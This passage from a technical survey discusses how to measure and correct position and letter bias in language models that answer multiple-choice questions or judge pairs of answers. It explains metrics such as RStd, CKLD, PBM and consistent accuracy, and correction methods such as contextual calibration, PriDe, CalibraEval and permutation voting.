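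The paper's DeepSeek judge had an average slot preference of −0.33 on pairs of different answers, or a third of a step towards the second answer. The same judge had a "Self-TIE" rate of 95.8%, apparently the share of ties when both answers were the same. If so, a test with identical answers would have found almost no bias in a judge that favours the second answer when the answers differ. When a judge may declare ties, the identical-answer test is best used alongside an ordinary swap test.

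### Accuracy in different positions

The measures so far don't depend on which answer is correct. If the tester knows the correct answers, the simplest measure is the accuracy range, the difference between a model's highest and lowest accuracy over the tested orders:

accuracy range = max accuracy(π) − min accuracy(π).

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues moved every correct answer on MMLU to A, then to B, C and D. The scores of gpt-3.5-turbo were 65.3%, 68.5%, 74.2% and 60.9%, a range of 13.3 points. Llama-30B's score fell from 68.2% at A to 41.2% at D, a range of 27.0 points. With every correct answer at A, Llama-30B beat gpt-3.5-turbo, although it scored 14 points lower on the original test.

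This accuracy range compares results on the whole test under different orders. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka instead chose the best and worst order separately for each question, which produces larger gaps. The range depends only on the highest and lowest results, so He et al. list the standard deviation of accuracy over the tested orders as an alternative. Both measures can be zero for a model that often changes its answers, as long as it gains as many correct answers as it loses.

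*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* used a placement test on questions from Chilean teacher exams. The researchers made four versions of the test, one for each position of the correct answer. In each version, they swapped the correct answer with the option in the chosen position and left the other two alone. Some models scored lower when the correct answer was at D, though the test can't show whether they avoided the letter or the last position. In the original test, the correct answers were spread roughly evenly over the four letters, and the models' scores were very close to the average of their four placement scores. A single score on a balanced test therefore did not reveal this bias.

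### Uneven recall and uneven choices

A tester with only one run of a benchmark can still look for bias with RStd, the standard deviation of a model's recalls for the different letters. With K letters, a recall of r_k for letter k and an average recall r̄,

RStd = √[ (1/K) Σ (r_k − r̄)² ].

The recall for A is the model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer is already at A, so it should be close to the accuracy after moving every correct answer there. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the standard deviation of the four placement scores above is 4.8 points, and the RStd from a single run in the original order was 5.5.

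This shortcut assumes that the correct answers were placed at random. If the questions with answer D happen to be harder, recall for D will be lower even without bias. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues checked the assumption by shuffling the options and found little change in the bias.

RStd is also noisy on small tests. An unbiased model that gets 70% of questions right would have an average RStd of about 7 points by chance on a test with 25 correct answers at each letter. On a test the size of MMLU, with about 3,500 per letter, the average would be about 0.6 points, far below the 5.5 points for gpt-3.5-turbo.

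A more obvious approach is to count how often the model chooses each letter. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues did this with samples of 1,000 MMLU questions, in which each letter was the correct answer to 250. Llama-30B chose A, B, C and D 34.6%, 27.3%, 22.3% and 15.8% of the time, and gpt-3.5-turbo chose them 22.5%, 25.6%, 32.3% and 19.6% of the time. These counts can show bias because the correct answers were balanced. If D were correct for 40% of the questions, a perfect model would choose D 40% of the time, and the count alone would make it look biased.

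Choice Kullback–Leibler divergence (CKLD) allows for an uneven answer key. Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, give the formula as

CKLD = Σ p_k log(p_k / q_k),

where p_k is the share of questions with correct answer k and q_k is the share on which the model chooses k. It is zero when the two distributions match. With natural logarithms, the counts above give 0.040 for Llama-30B and 0.017 for gpt-3.5-turbo. CKLD becomes infinite if a model never chooses a letter that is sometimes correct, so one rarely used letter can dominate the result.

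The survey by He and colleagues uses the name "cKLD" for a different formula, which compares the contents a model chooses across different orders of the options with a uniform distribution. A perfectly consistent model would get the highest possible value on this measure because it always chooses the same content, whereas with the formula above, a low value is good.

A model can score well on RStd and CKLD without being accurate. On a large, balanced test of four-option questions, a model that guesses at random has a recall of about 25% for every letter and chooses each letter about equally often. It scores close to zero on both measures, even though about 75% of its answers are wrong. A fix that pushed a model towards guessing would look like a success on these measures, so papers need to report accuracy alongside them.

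### Right in both orders

Consistent accuracy requires a model to be both stable and right. For a judge, it is the share of pairs that the judge decides correctly in both orders. When the judge must choose one of two answers and every output is valid, consistent accuracy has an exact relationship with ordinary accuracy.

Let c be the share of pairs that the judge gets right in both orders, w the share that it gets wrong in both, and f the share on which its verdict flips. Every pair belongs to one of these groups, so c + w + f = 1. Consistent accuracy is c, and consistency is c + w. Each pair produces two verdicts. Both are right for the pairs in c, and neither is right for those in w. On a flipped pair the judge prefers a different answer each time, so exactly one of its two verdicts must be right. Accuracy over all the verdicts is therefore

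accuracy = c + f/2 = consistent accuracy + (1 − consistency) / 2.

A judge gets half credit toward accuracy for every pair on which its two verdicts conflict. A judge that always picks "A" gives conflicting verdicts on every pair, so its accuracy is 50% and its consistent accuracy is 0%.

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before training it with their method, PA-GRPO. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversation prompts, its consistent accuracy was 22.2% and its consistency was 25.2%. The formula gives 22.2 + 74.8/2 = 59.6%, which matches the accuracy in the paper. Almost two thirds of that score came from pairs on which the model gave conflicting verdicts. When it gave the same verdict twice, it was right 88% of the time.

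The paper's RStd for the same test also indicates whether the flips tended towards one slot. With two labels, RStd is half the difference between their recalls, so the reported value of 0.364 means a difference of about 73 percentage points. If the paper calculated RStd over both orders, the model was right about 96% of the time when the better answer was in one slot and 23% when it was in the other. That would mean nearly all its flips went towards the same slot, although RStd can't show which one.

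The formula can be used to check published results quickly. It also matches the untrained model's accuracy on PreferenceBench and RewardBench to within rounding. On JudgeBench, it predicts 38.7% for the untrained model and 48.7% for Qwen3-32B, but the paper reports 35.0% and 55.4%. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues do not explain these differences. Counting unreadable outputs as wrong could explain accuracy that is lower than predicted but not higher, so the three columns may not cover the same set of verdicts.

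For multiple-choice questions, the same paper uses "consistent accuracy" to mean a much easier standard. A question counts as correct if the right answer is the model's most frequent choice over the 24 orders. A model that chose the right answer in 9 orders and each wrong one in 5 would get full credit. On ARC-Challenge, the untrained Llama model had an accuracy of 73.0% and a "consistent accuracy" of 78.9%. Under the strict definition for judges, consistent accuracy can't exceed accuracy, because a model can't be right in every order more often than it is right on average. The multiple-choice figure shows how well the model would do by voting over all 24 orders, which is useful but gives little information about how it behaves in a single order.

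### A measure based on probabilities

Changes of answer are a coarse signal, since a model's probabilities can move a long way before its top choice changes. Guda and colleagues propose a permutation bias metric (PBM) that uses the probabilities themselves and needs no correct answers. For each option, they record the probability that the model gives to its content in every order, calculate the variance of those probabilities, and average over the n options:

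PBM = (1/n) Σ Var_π [ P(o_i | π) ].

If the content alone determined the probabilities, each option would have the same probability in every order, and PBM would be zero. If a model always answers "A" with certainty on a question with four options, each option has a probability of 1 in a quarter of the orders and 0 in the rest, so PBM is 0.19. The full calculation needs all n! orders of n options, or 40,320 for a question with eight options, so Guda and colleagues sampled at most 24 when they used the metric for training.

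PBM depends on confidence as well as bias. A model that gave every option 25% in every order would get a perfect score of zero without favouring any answer. To guard against this when training models to lower PBM, Guda and colleagues added a term to the training objective that penalises such even probabilities. A model that gives 26% to whatever option comes first and divides the rest equally also scores well. It always picks the first option, so its answer to every question flips when a different option comes first, but its PBM is only about 0.00003.

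The metrics can disagree about whether a fix reduces bias. Guda and colleagues tested PriDe, which removes an estimated prior from the output probabilities, with three small models on four benchmarks. On average it lowered RStd by 24%, which indicates less bias, but raised CKLD by 43% and PBM by 188%, which indicates more. With the model Phi-2 on a test of telecommunications knowledge, PBM rose from 0.030 to 0.130, while the share of answers that changed when the options were reversed fell from 81% to 75%. One possible reason is that the correction made the probabilities more extreme, which increases their variance even if the model changes its answer less often.

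The table lists what a tester needs for each measure.

| Measure | Correct answers | Probabilities | Orders per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, consistency | No | No | Two or more |
| Directional preference | No | No | Two |
| Signed score, identical answers | No | No | One |
| Accuracy range | Yes | No | Two or more |
| RStd | Yes | No | One |
| CKLD | Only the share at each letter | No | One |
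| Consistent accuracy | Yes | No | Two or more |
| PBM | No | Yes | All, or a sample |

### Noise that looks like order bias

Many models choose their words partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same prompt. A swap test counts these changes as flips, although the order of the options didn't cause them. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) works out how large the effect can be. Suppose a judge has a stable preference for one answer and picks it with probability p each time, regardless of order. It will contradict itself with probability

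2p(1 − p),

which is never more than 50%. A judge that pays no attention to content and picks the first slot with probability q contradicts itself when it picks the same slot twice, with probability q² + (1 − q)². That is never less than 50%. A flip rate well above 50% therefore points to position, but one below 50% could come from noise, a mild position bias or both. Two of the judges in the paper, a Llama and a Qwen model, fell into this unclear range.

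The direction of the flips helps to distinguish position bias from noise. In the noise model, the judge picks the first slot twice with probability p(1 − p) and the second slot twice with the same probability, so noise alone should split the flips about evenly, as with Judge 2. But an even split doesn't prove that noise is the cause, because the judge might favour the first slot on some kinds of question and the second on others.

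The direct control for noise is to repeat a request without changing the order. *JEV versus LLMs* sent 493 identical requests a second time, and the winner changed in 1.4% of cases, compared with more than 8% after a swap, so noise explains only a small part of the flips. In the general formula for this control given by He and colleagues, the score is the share of an item's repeats that give its most common outcome, averaged over all items. Setting the temperature to zero reduces noise by making the model take its most probable token at each step, and Zheng, Yuan and colleagues did this in their tests.

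A stable overall score doesn't show that individual answers are stable, because gains and losses can cancel out in the total. When eight models answered the pedagogy benchmark's 899 questions 20 times, the standard deviation of accuracy was at most 0.43 percentage points, but individual answers may have changed much more often.

A fix can also seem to remove more bias than it does. Averaging a judge's scores over ten different orders reduces random error as well as position bias, so the result may improve even if the judge had no bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) separates the two effects in judges that choose a score from a list of descriptions. It compares ten judgments in balanced orders with ten in random orders and ten in the same fixed order. Averaging reduces random error equally in all three sets, so any advantage of the balanced orders over the fixed one comes from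 removing bias.

### Orders, unreadable answers and ties

The choice of orders can hide a bias. Wei and colleagues compared each list with its reverse, which requires only two orders, but the middle option doesn't move when the number of options is odd. A model that always answered "C" to five-option questions would choose the same content both times and seem perfectly consistent. Rotations put every option in every position once, but they mostly leave the same options next to each other, so Zheng, Yuan and colleagues added the reversed list to the four rotations in their training data. With ten orders per item, random sampling may be good enough, since exactly balanced orders had no clear advantage over random ones in 10 of 12 comparisons in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*.

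Testers have to decide how to count outputs that don't contain a usable answer. Suppose a judge keeps its verdict on 60 of 100 pairs, flips on 20, and gives an unreadable answer in at least one order on the remaining 20. Its consistency is 75% if the tester drops the unreadable pairs and 60% if they count as failures. A fix that makes a model refuse difficult comparisons could raise the first figure without improving any verdict. Flaws in the program that reads the answers can also cause unreadable results. An early version of the pedagogy benchmark's program put small models at a disadvantage because it couldn't read answers that differed slightly from the expected format. The final version accepted answers such as "Correct Answer: A", and the researchers excluded any model with more than 5% unreadable responses.

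Ties cause a similar problem. A judge that always declares a tie is consistent and has no directional preference, but it is useless. A judge may also prefer X in one order and declare a tie in the other, which some testers count as a contradiction and others as partial agreement. *BayesJudge* leaves ties out of its count of biased pairs and keeps a separate category for changes that don't follow either slot. The formula linking accuracy to consistent accuracy fails when ties are allowed, because a judge that declares a tie in one order and picks the worse answer in the other gets neither verdict right.

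An uneven answer key can inflate a biased model's score. If 40% of the correct answers are at D, a model that picks D whenever it is unsure will score higher than an unbiased model with the same knowledge. Removing the bias would lower the model's score and make the fix look harmful. Testing every item in several orders, so that each correct answer appears in each position equally often, avoids this problem.

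### What a debiasing claim should report

A fix could turn Judge 1 into Judge 2 by making its flips split evenly. Directional preference would fall from 18 points to zero, and the contest between X and Y would become fair on average, but the judge would still contradict itself on 30 of 100 pairs. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the user cares about the totals or the single verdicts. Research on harder pairs will also tend to find more flips, so figures from different test sets aren't directly comparable. At a minimum, a claim that a method reduces selection bias should give the following, before and after the fix and on the same items:

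- accuracy averaged over the tested orders, and for judges the strict consistent accuracy;
- consistency or flip rate, with its formula, the number of orders, and whether the labels, the order or both changed;
- directional preference with its sign, or for multiple choice the recall at each letter;
- the rate of change when the same order is repeated, and the result of spending the same number of runs on one fixed order if the method uses several;
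- the number of ties and unreadable outputs and how the tester counted them;
- the number of items, the spread of correct answers over the positions, and a margin of error for each difference.

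## Can the preference be subtracted from the model's output probabilities?

If a model favours the letter A by about the same amount on every question, a tester can measure that preference and divide it out of the output probabilities without retraining the model. The idea is older than research on option order. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues developed it in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) to classify short texts with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. They put a few solved examples in the prompt, such as film reviews marked "Positive" or "Negative", and compared the probabilities of the two label words after a new review. With four examples, changing only their order could raise the accuracy of a small version of GPT-3 from 54.3% to 93.4%.

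Zhao and colleagues traced this instability to three biases:

- Majority label bias is a tendency to repeat the label that is most common among the examples.
- Recency bias is a tendency to repeat labels from the end of the prompt. After three positive examples and one negative one, the model called nearly 90% of reviews negative.
- Common token bias favours words that are frequent in the training text. On a balanced test with 14 topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

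None of these is selection bias in the sense used here, because the prompt contains no list of options to reorder. But Zhao and colleagues found that together they usually just shifted the label probabilities, and a standing preference for option A would have a similar effect.

### Contextual calibration

To measure the shift, Zhao and colleagues replaced the review with a content-free input, such as "N/A". A neutral model would give each label 50%. After two examples, one negative and one positive, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. If p(i) is the probability of label i for a real input and p_cf(i) is its probability for the content-free input, contextual calibration picks the label with the largest value of

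p(i) / p_cf(i).

Suppose GPT-3 gives a real review 58% for "Positive" and 42% for "Negative". The quotients are 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 and 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10, so the answer changes to "Negative". With two labels, the correction raises the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%. Zhao and colleagues call the correction calibration and compare it to zeroing a weighing scale, whereas in statistics the word usually means making a model's confidence match its accuracy.

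The correction used the average of the probabilities from three content-free inputs. When the largest GPT-3 model classified news into four topics with no examples in the prompt, the correction raised its accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9%. It made little difference where the model was already accurate. On film reviews, with eight examples in the prompt, accuracy went from 95.6% to 95.3%.

### Why a content-free input can mislead

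The result depends on which content-free input the tester chooses. In one test on film reviews, a small GPT-3 scored 66.5% without correction, 69.1% when the content-free input was "the", and 79.4% when it was "the man". The prior evidently varied between content-free inputs.

Some inputs meant to be blank also carry meaning. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives an example from a task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. With "N/A" in both places, the two texts match, and the model leans towards "entailment", the label for a sentence that does answer the question. Dividing by these probabilities would penalise "entailment" even when it is correct, because the texts in the blank prompt happened to match.

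If every option in a multiple-choice question or a pair of answers reads "N/A", the model has to choose between identical texts, which it may do differently from choosing between real options. *CalibraEval* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2024) tried contextual calibration on six LLM judges, replacing both answers with "N/A" to estimate the prior, and measured how well the judges' verdicts agreed when the answers changed places or letters. Averaged over three benchmarks, agreement fell for all six judges. A variant that uses random words from the task's own texts instead of "N/A" raised agreement for three judges and lowered it for the other three.

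### PriDe: estimating the prior from real questions

PriDe, the method of Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, uses real questions instead of blank ones. It assumes that the probability of a letter is the product of two parts, a preference for the letter and a belief about the option next to it:

P_observed(letter i) = P_prior(letter i) × P_content(option at i) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The belief about an option must stay the same when the options move, and the preference for a letter must not depend on which option is next to it. The prior includes both label bias and position bias.

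To separate the two parts, PriDe runs a question in all its cyclic permutations, so that every letter stands next to every option once. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Over the full set of rotations, the content terms for A add up to the same total as those for B, C or D, because all four letters have met the same four options. Any remaining difference between the letters must come from the prior. For a question with n options, this gives

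P_prior(i) ∝ exp[ (1/n) Σ log P_observed(i) ],

with the sum taken over the n rotations. In words, the prior is the geometric mean of a letter's probabilities, rescaled so that the letters add up to one. The calculation doesn't use the correct answers.

PriDe does this for only a small share of the test questions, typically 5%, and averages their priors into one global prior. For these questions, it takes the answer from the average over the rotations. Every other question needs only a single run, followed by a division:

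P_corrected(i) ∝ P_observed(i) / P_prior(i).

With four options, the cost is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 = 1.15 runs per question, compared with 4 runs for rotating every question.

### A worked example

An invented question has the options W, X, Y and Z. The table shows the probabilities that a model gives to the four letters in each rotation.

| Order of the options | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W, X, Y, Z | 45% | 30% | 15% | 10% |
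| X, Y, Z, W | 56% | 14% | 9% | 21% |
| Y, Z, W, X | 32% | 11% | 24% | 32% |
| Z, W, X, Y | 23% | 26% | 34% | 17% |
| Geometric mean | 37% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Prior, after rescaling | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The model favours A over each other letter by 2 to 1. Suppose the global prior also has these values, and the model receives the question only in its original order.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
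| Observed probability | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Prior | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Observed ÷ prior | 1.125 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Corrected probability | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The answer moves from A to B because W's clear lead in the observed probabilities came entirely from the letter next to it. A would have remained the answer if its observed probability had been more than twice B's.

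### What PriDe achieves

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues tested PriDe on 20 models, with no examples in the prompt. The table shows the average changes, in percentage points, in accuracy and in RStd, which measures the spread of recall across the answer letters. Before correction, average RStd was about 10.9 on ARC-Challenge and 13.2 on CommonsenseQA.

| Benchmark | Method | Runs per question | RStd | Accuracy |
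|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | PriDe, 5% of questions | 1.15 | −5.6 | +1.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | PriDe, 40% of questions | 2.2 | −7.3 | +2.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | Every question rotated | 4 | −8.6 | +5.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | PriDe, 5% of questions | 1.2 | −6.9 | +1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | PriDe, 40% of questions | 2.6 | −8.9 | +4.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | Every question rotated | 5 | −11.2 | +7.9 |

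With 15% to 20% more computing, PriDe removed about half of the unevenness. Most of the possible gain in accuracy required more runs. The results in the 40% rows are also better than subtraction alone would produce, because they include the 40% of questions answered by averaging over rotations.

The benefit was smaller for models that already had little bias, and some became more biased. On MMLU, gpt-3.5-turbo's RStd fell from 5.5 to 2.8, and its accuracy rose from 67.2% to 68.0%. But Llama-2-70B's RStd rose from 4.1 to 5.7 on MMLU and from 2.3 to 5.2 on ARC-Challenge. When a model's preference is small, an error in the estimated prior can be larger than the bias being removed.

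PriDe corrects some wrong answers and makes some right answers wrong, so the gain in accuracy is the difference between the two. In one run on MMLU, it changed 37.2% of Llama-2-7B's answers. Of the changed answers, 33.3% went from wrong to right, 22.2% from right to wrong, and the rest from one wrong answer to another. It changed only 4.0% of gpt-3.5-turbo's answers, and of those, 40.8% went from wrong to right and 34.5% from right to wrong.

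Estimates of the prior from 2% of the questions were similar to those from 20%. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues also estimated a prior on each of five sets of questions, ARC-Challenge and four subject areas of MMLU, and applied it to the others. These priors still reduced the bias, though accuracy could fall slightly when the subjects were far apart, as when a prior from the humanities was applied to ARC-Challenge. They recommend estimating the prior again when the questions are likely to change.

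### When the preference varies between questions

PriDe's product formula allows each question to have its own prior, but the correction uses one prior for all of them. Suppose the model favours A by 2 to 1 on a quarter of the questions, B by the same amount on another quarter, C on another and D on the rest. The average prior is then 25% for every letter, so dividing by it changes nothing, although the model is biased on every question.

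Correcting with a global prior can also introduce a bias. On a two-option question where the model has no preference for either letter, it might give A 55% and B 45% based only on the content. If the global prior favours A by 2 to 1, the correction raises B to 62% and reverses the model's choice.

Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested how much of the bias a global prior removes. They ran 41 open models on 12 benchmarks, showed every question in all its rotations, and estimated PriDe's prior from 5% of the questions. Their analysis rests on a simple observation. If a model keeps choosing the same content, its answers land on every letter exactly once over the rotations, so only the questions on which it changes its choice can make the letter counts uneven. This leads to an exact formula:

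unevenness of all answers = flip rate × skew,

where unevenness is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of the answers, and skew is the same quantity for the flipped questions only. Judge 1 from the earlier example flipped on 30% of pairs, and 80% of its verdicts on those pairs went to the first slot. Its skew is 0.30, and its overall unevenness is 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. Judge 2 had the same flip rate but no skew.

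On benchmarks with at least three options, PriDe reduced the skew by about a third on average but left the flip rate almost unchanged. The gap between a model's highest and lowest accuracy across placements of the correct answer fell from an average of 16.7 points to 9.6, and average accuracy rose by 0.5 points. But when Ok and colleagues compared pairs of models on a benchmark, the order of the options changed which model scored higher for 15.4% of pairs, both with and without PriDe.

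If the product formula were exact and the prior were the same for every question, PriDe would have eliminated the flips, apart from ties. One test question shows how flips can remain. When asked what type of energy a radiator gives off, Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered "A" in all four rotations, so it was right only when "heat" was at A. The table shows the probabilities in the other three rotations.

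| Position of "heat" | Option at A | Probability of A | Probability of "heat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Electrical | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| C | Solar | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| D | Light | 0.68 | 0.32 |

Suppose a global prior favoured A over every other letter by 1.5 to 1. Dividing by it would correct the first two answers, but the last would still be "light", because 0.68 is more than twice 0.32. The model would be right more often and choose A less often, but the question would still count as a flip.

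The estimated prior contains real information about the models. As a control, Ok and colleagues shuffled the prior's values among the letters before dividing. The unshuffled prior lowered the skew and raised accuracy by 0.5 points, while the shuffled one raised the skew and lowered accuracy by 0.6. They also added artificial letter preferences of the same strength to every MMLU question and estimated the prior again. PriDe removed most of the added preference, whichever letters it favoured. The method therefore works well when its assumption is true, and the remaining flips show that models' own preferences are less regular.

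Ok and colleagues do not separate errors in the estimate from preferences that vary between questions, so it is less clear which part of the assumption fails. Estimation errors could matter on small benchmarks, such as their set of 219 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where a 5% sample is only 11 questions.

The preference may also vary with the model's uncertainty. If a model's preference for a letter were stronger when it was guessing, a global prior would correct hard questions too little and easy ones too much. Ok and colleagues found that flips were concentrated on questions where the model's top two options had similar probabilities. When one flipped and one stable question were chosen at random, the flipped question had the smaller gap between those probabilities about 85% of the time. But this doesn't show that the preference grows with uncertainty, because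 a constant preference would also overturn mainly close decisions.

Some preferences are for the options themselves. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) describes models that favour popular options, and proposes a separate prior for each question that gives more weight to the more popular ones. This preference isn't selection bias, and a letter prior can't represent it, because a popular option keeps its advantage in every position. Correcting it also takes more information, since the method needs a small set of questions with known answers to estimate how strong the preference is.

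### CalibraEval: learning the correction from swapped pairs

Li, Chu and colleagues argue that the letter preference and the belief about the content may combine in a more complicated way than by multiplication. Their method for LLM judges, CalibraEval, learns a curve g that converts the observed probability of "A" into a corrected one, without specifying how the preference and the belief combine.

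The judge sees each pair of answers in three versions. Let s₀ be the probability of "A" in the original prompt. In the second version the answers change places but keep their letters, and the probability of "A" is s₁. In the third version they exchange letters, so that "A" now refers to the other answer, and its probability is s₂. An unbiased judge would have s₀ = s₁ and s₀ + s₂ = 1. CalibraEval looks for the curve that comes closest to these conditions, by minimising the sum over all pairs of

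[g(s₀) + g(s₂) − 1]² + [g(s₀) − g(s₁)]² − λ[g(s₀) − g(s₂)]².

The first two terms penalise inconsistency. The third rewards keeping the two answers apart, because without it a curve that returned 50% for everything would be a perfect solution. Li, Chu and colleagues set its weight λ to 0.5. They also require that g never decrease, so a higher observed probability can't lead to a lower corrected one. Fitting the curve this way doesn't require knowing which answer is better.

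Suppose a judge gives s₀ = 0.8, s₁ = 0.7 and s₂ = 0.6. It always picks "A", even when the letter moves to the other answer. Without correction, the expression equals 0.16 + 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.15. A curve that maps 0.6 to 0.3, and both 0.7 and 0.8 to 0.7, lowers it to −0.08, and the judge then prefers the same answer in all three versions. A curve that always returned 0.5 would give 0.

The algorithm sorts all the observed probabilities, adjusts their corrected values step by step to lower the total, and fits a rising line through the results so it can handle new pairs.

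Li, Chu and colleagues compared the methods on RewardBench, MT-Bench and PreferenceBench. The table gives Fleiss' kappa for the judges' verdicts across the swaps, averaged over the three benchmarks. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 100 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | No correction | Contextual calibration | PriDe | CalibraEval |
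|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 31.1 | 25.3 | 37.4 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.6 | 20.1 | 23.7 | 27.6 |
| Qwen-14B | 28.7 | 11.1 | 30.2 | 35.7 |
| Qwen-72B | 77.5 | 72.7 | 77.9 | 80.0 |
| ChatGPT | 40.7 | 36.5 | 44.0 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 78.5 |

CalibraEval had the best average for every judge, but its lead over PriDe was often small. The choice of judge mattered far more than the correction. Qwen-72B without correction was much more consistent than Qwen-14B with CalibraEval.

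Accuracy also rose in most of the tests. On RewardBench, ChatGPT's accuracy was 65.3% without correction, 66.4% with PriDe and 67.1% with CalibraEval, while its RStd fell from 16.8 to 8.5 with PriDe and to 5.5 with CalibraEval. On MT-Bench, PriDe hardly helped Qwen-14B, but CalibraEval reduced its RStd from 17.2 to 6.3 and raised its accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%.

The gains in agreement may be somewhat overstated, because in the main experiment Li, Chu and colleagues fitted the curve to the same pairs on which they measured agreement, and the fitting procedure directly rewards agreement. The gains in accuracy are more convincing because the procedure didn't use the correct answers. In a separate test with ChatGPT, a curve fitted to 10% of the pairs gave more than 85% of the full improvement when applied to the whole set, which suggests that overfitting isn't the main reason for the gains.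 Fitting the curve in the main experiment also required running every pair in three versions, which added computation.

A more flexible correction adds little when the judge must choose between two answers. With PriDe, the verdict is "A" whenever the observed probability of "A" is higher than the prior for "A". CalibraEval's curve never decreases, so its verdict is also "A" whenever that probability is above a certain threshold. The two methods can give different verdicts only because their thresholds differ. Neither can correct a judge that favours the first answer on some questions and the second on others, unless those questions also differ in the observed probability of "A".

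### Where subtraction stops working

All these methods need the probabilities of the answer letters. If a commercial service returns only text, a tester can estimate them by repeating the same request and counting the answers. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues did this for gpt-3.5-turbo, sampling 100 answers for each set of probabilities, so the figure of 1.15 runs per question doesn't apply to such a model. The estimates are also imprecise. If a letter's true probability is 30%, an estimate from 100 answers has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points. If a letter never appears in the sample, its estimated probability is zero, which has no logarithm, so PriDe's formula needs an extra adjustment.

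The prior is also specific to the prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that changing the examples, their order or the format changed the prediction for the same blank input. A tester who edits the prompt, changes the labels or adds an option should therefore estimate the prior again. Li, Chu and colleagues tested CalibraEval with four prompt templates and four pairs of labels, including "Alice" and "Bob", and agreement improved with all of them. CalibraEval and PriDe both helped less as the number of examples in the prompt rose from one to three. PriDe's average gain in accuracy on ARC-Challenge was 1.3 points with no examples and 0.7 points with five.

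The preference is hardest to subtract when a model reasons before it answers. Once its chain of thought has concluded that the answer is C, the model is almost certain to output C. Suppose C has a probability of 99.7% and each of the other three letters has 0.1%. Even if the prior is 40% for C and 20% for each other letter, dividing by the prior and renormalizing lowers C only to 99.4%. If a preference for the third option influenced the reasoning, it did so before the correction was applied.

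A tester could instead run the whole chain of thought many times, treat the share of runs ending in each letter as that letter's probability, and estimate a prior from those probabilities. This would capture a preference that acted during the reasoning, but it would take much more computation. The 100 samples that Zheng, Zhou and colleagues used for gpt-3.5-turbo required only one letter each. Here the tester would have to generate a full chain of thought for each sample, and repeat the sampling for every rotation of the questions in the estimation set and for every question to be corrected.

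## Does asking in several orders, or without option letters, solve the problem?

A tester can ask the same question with the options in several orders and combine the answers, instead of estimating a preference and subtracting it. This can cancel a preference that changes from question to question, and it works with services that return only text, but it requires extra runs. Another approach is to remove the option letters, so that the model cannot favour one, or to remove the list of options entirely.

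### Combining several orders

Shuffling each question's options once is the version that takes the least compute. It stops a model biased toward D from scoring higher just because the test often puts the correct answer at D. But the model still answers each question in only one order, so a single shuffle makes the total score fairer without making any individual answer more reliable.

To get more reliable answers, the tester has to run each question several times. Running every possible order soon becomes impractical as the number of options grows, but using only rotations (cyclic permutations) takes one run per option.

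| Options | Rotations | All orders |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 5 | 120 |
| 8 | 8 | 40,320 |
| 10 | 10 | 3,628,800 |

Two common ways to combine the runs are majority voting and averaging. In a majority vote, each run counts as one vote for the content that the model chose. In averaging, the tester picks the option with the highest average probability across the runs. Voting needs only the model's text, while averaging needs the probabilities but takes into account options that came a close second.

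The radiator question from the previous section shows how voting and averaging differ. Phi-3-mini answered "A" in all four orders, so each option gets one vote and the result is a tie. But "heat" was a clear second in the three orders where it wasn't at A, while each wrong option did well mainly when it was at A. Averaging therefore picks "heat", the correct answer.

If the tester averages over all 24 orders of the four options, the final answer can't depend on the original order, because the same 24 runs are used in every case. This doesn't show whether the answer is right. The model itself also stays as biased as before, so the bias returns when someone asks a question only once.

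Rotations guarantee less. They cancel a fixed preference for a position or letter but mostly preserve which option follows which. In the four rotations of W, X, Y, Z, option X comes directly after W in three lists, and Y comes directly after W in none. A tester who starts from W, Y, X, Z gets four different lists and may get a different final answer.

The position of a wrong option relative to the correct answer can affect which mistake a model makes, with almost no effect on its accuracy. *SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) tested Claude 3 Haiku on MMLU and identified the wrong option most similar in meaning to each correct answer. The selection rate for that option was 43.6% when it was next to the correct answer and 33.4% when it was elsewhere. These must be shares of the model's errors, since it answered about 67% of the questions correctly in both cases.

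A better choice of orders can balance each option's neighbours without extra runs. In the four lists WXZY, XYWZ, YZXW and ZWYX, each option appears exactly once in each position and directly follows every other option exactly once. Effects that depend on three or more options can remain.

In practice, rotations remove most of the measurable unevenness, as Zheng, Zhou and colleagues found when they compared them with PriDe.

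### Cheaper voting

Guda and colleagues reduce the computation needed to use many orders by processing the question only once. A language model can store the intermediate results of attention for each token in a key-value (KV) cache and reuse them when it processes later tokens. Because attention is causal, the results for the question don't depend on the options that follow it, so they are the same in every order.

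The method, called BaQCKV, stores these results and reprocesses only the options for each order. It then averages the probabilities, although the paper calls this majority voting. For questions with more than four options, it uses a sample of 24 orders.

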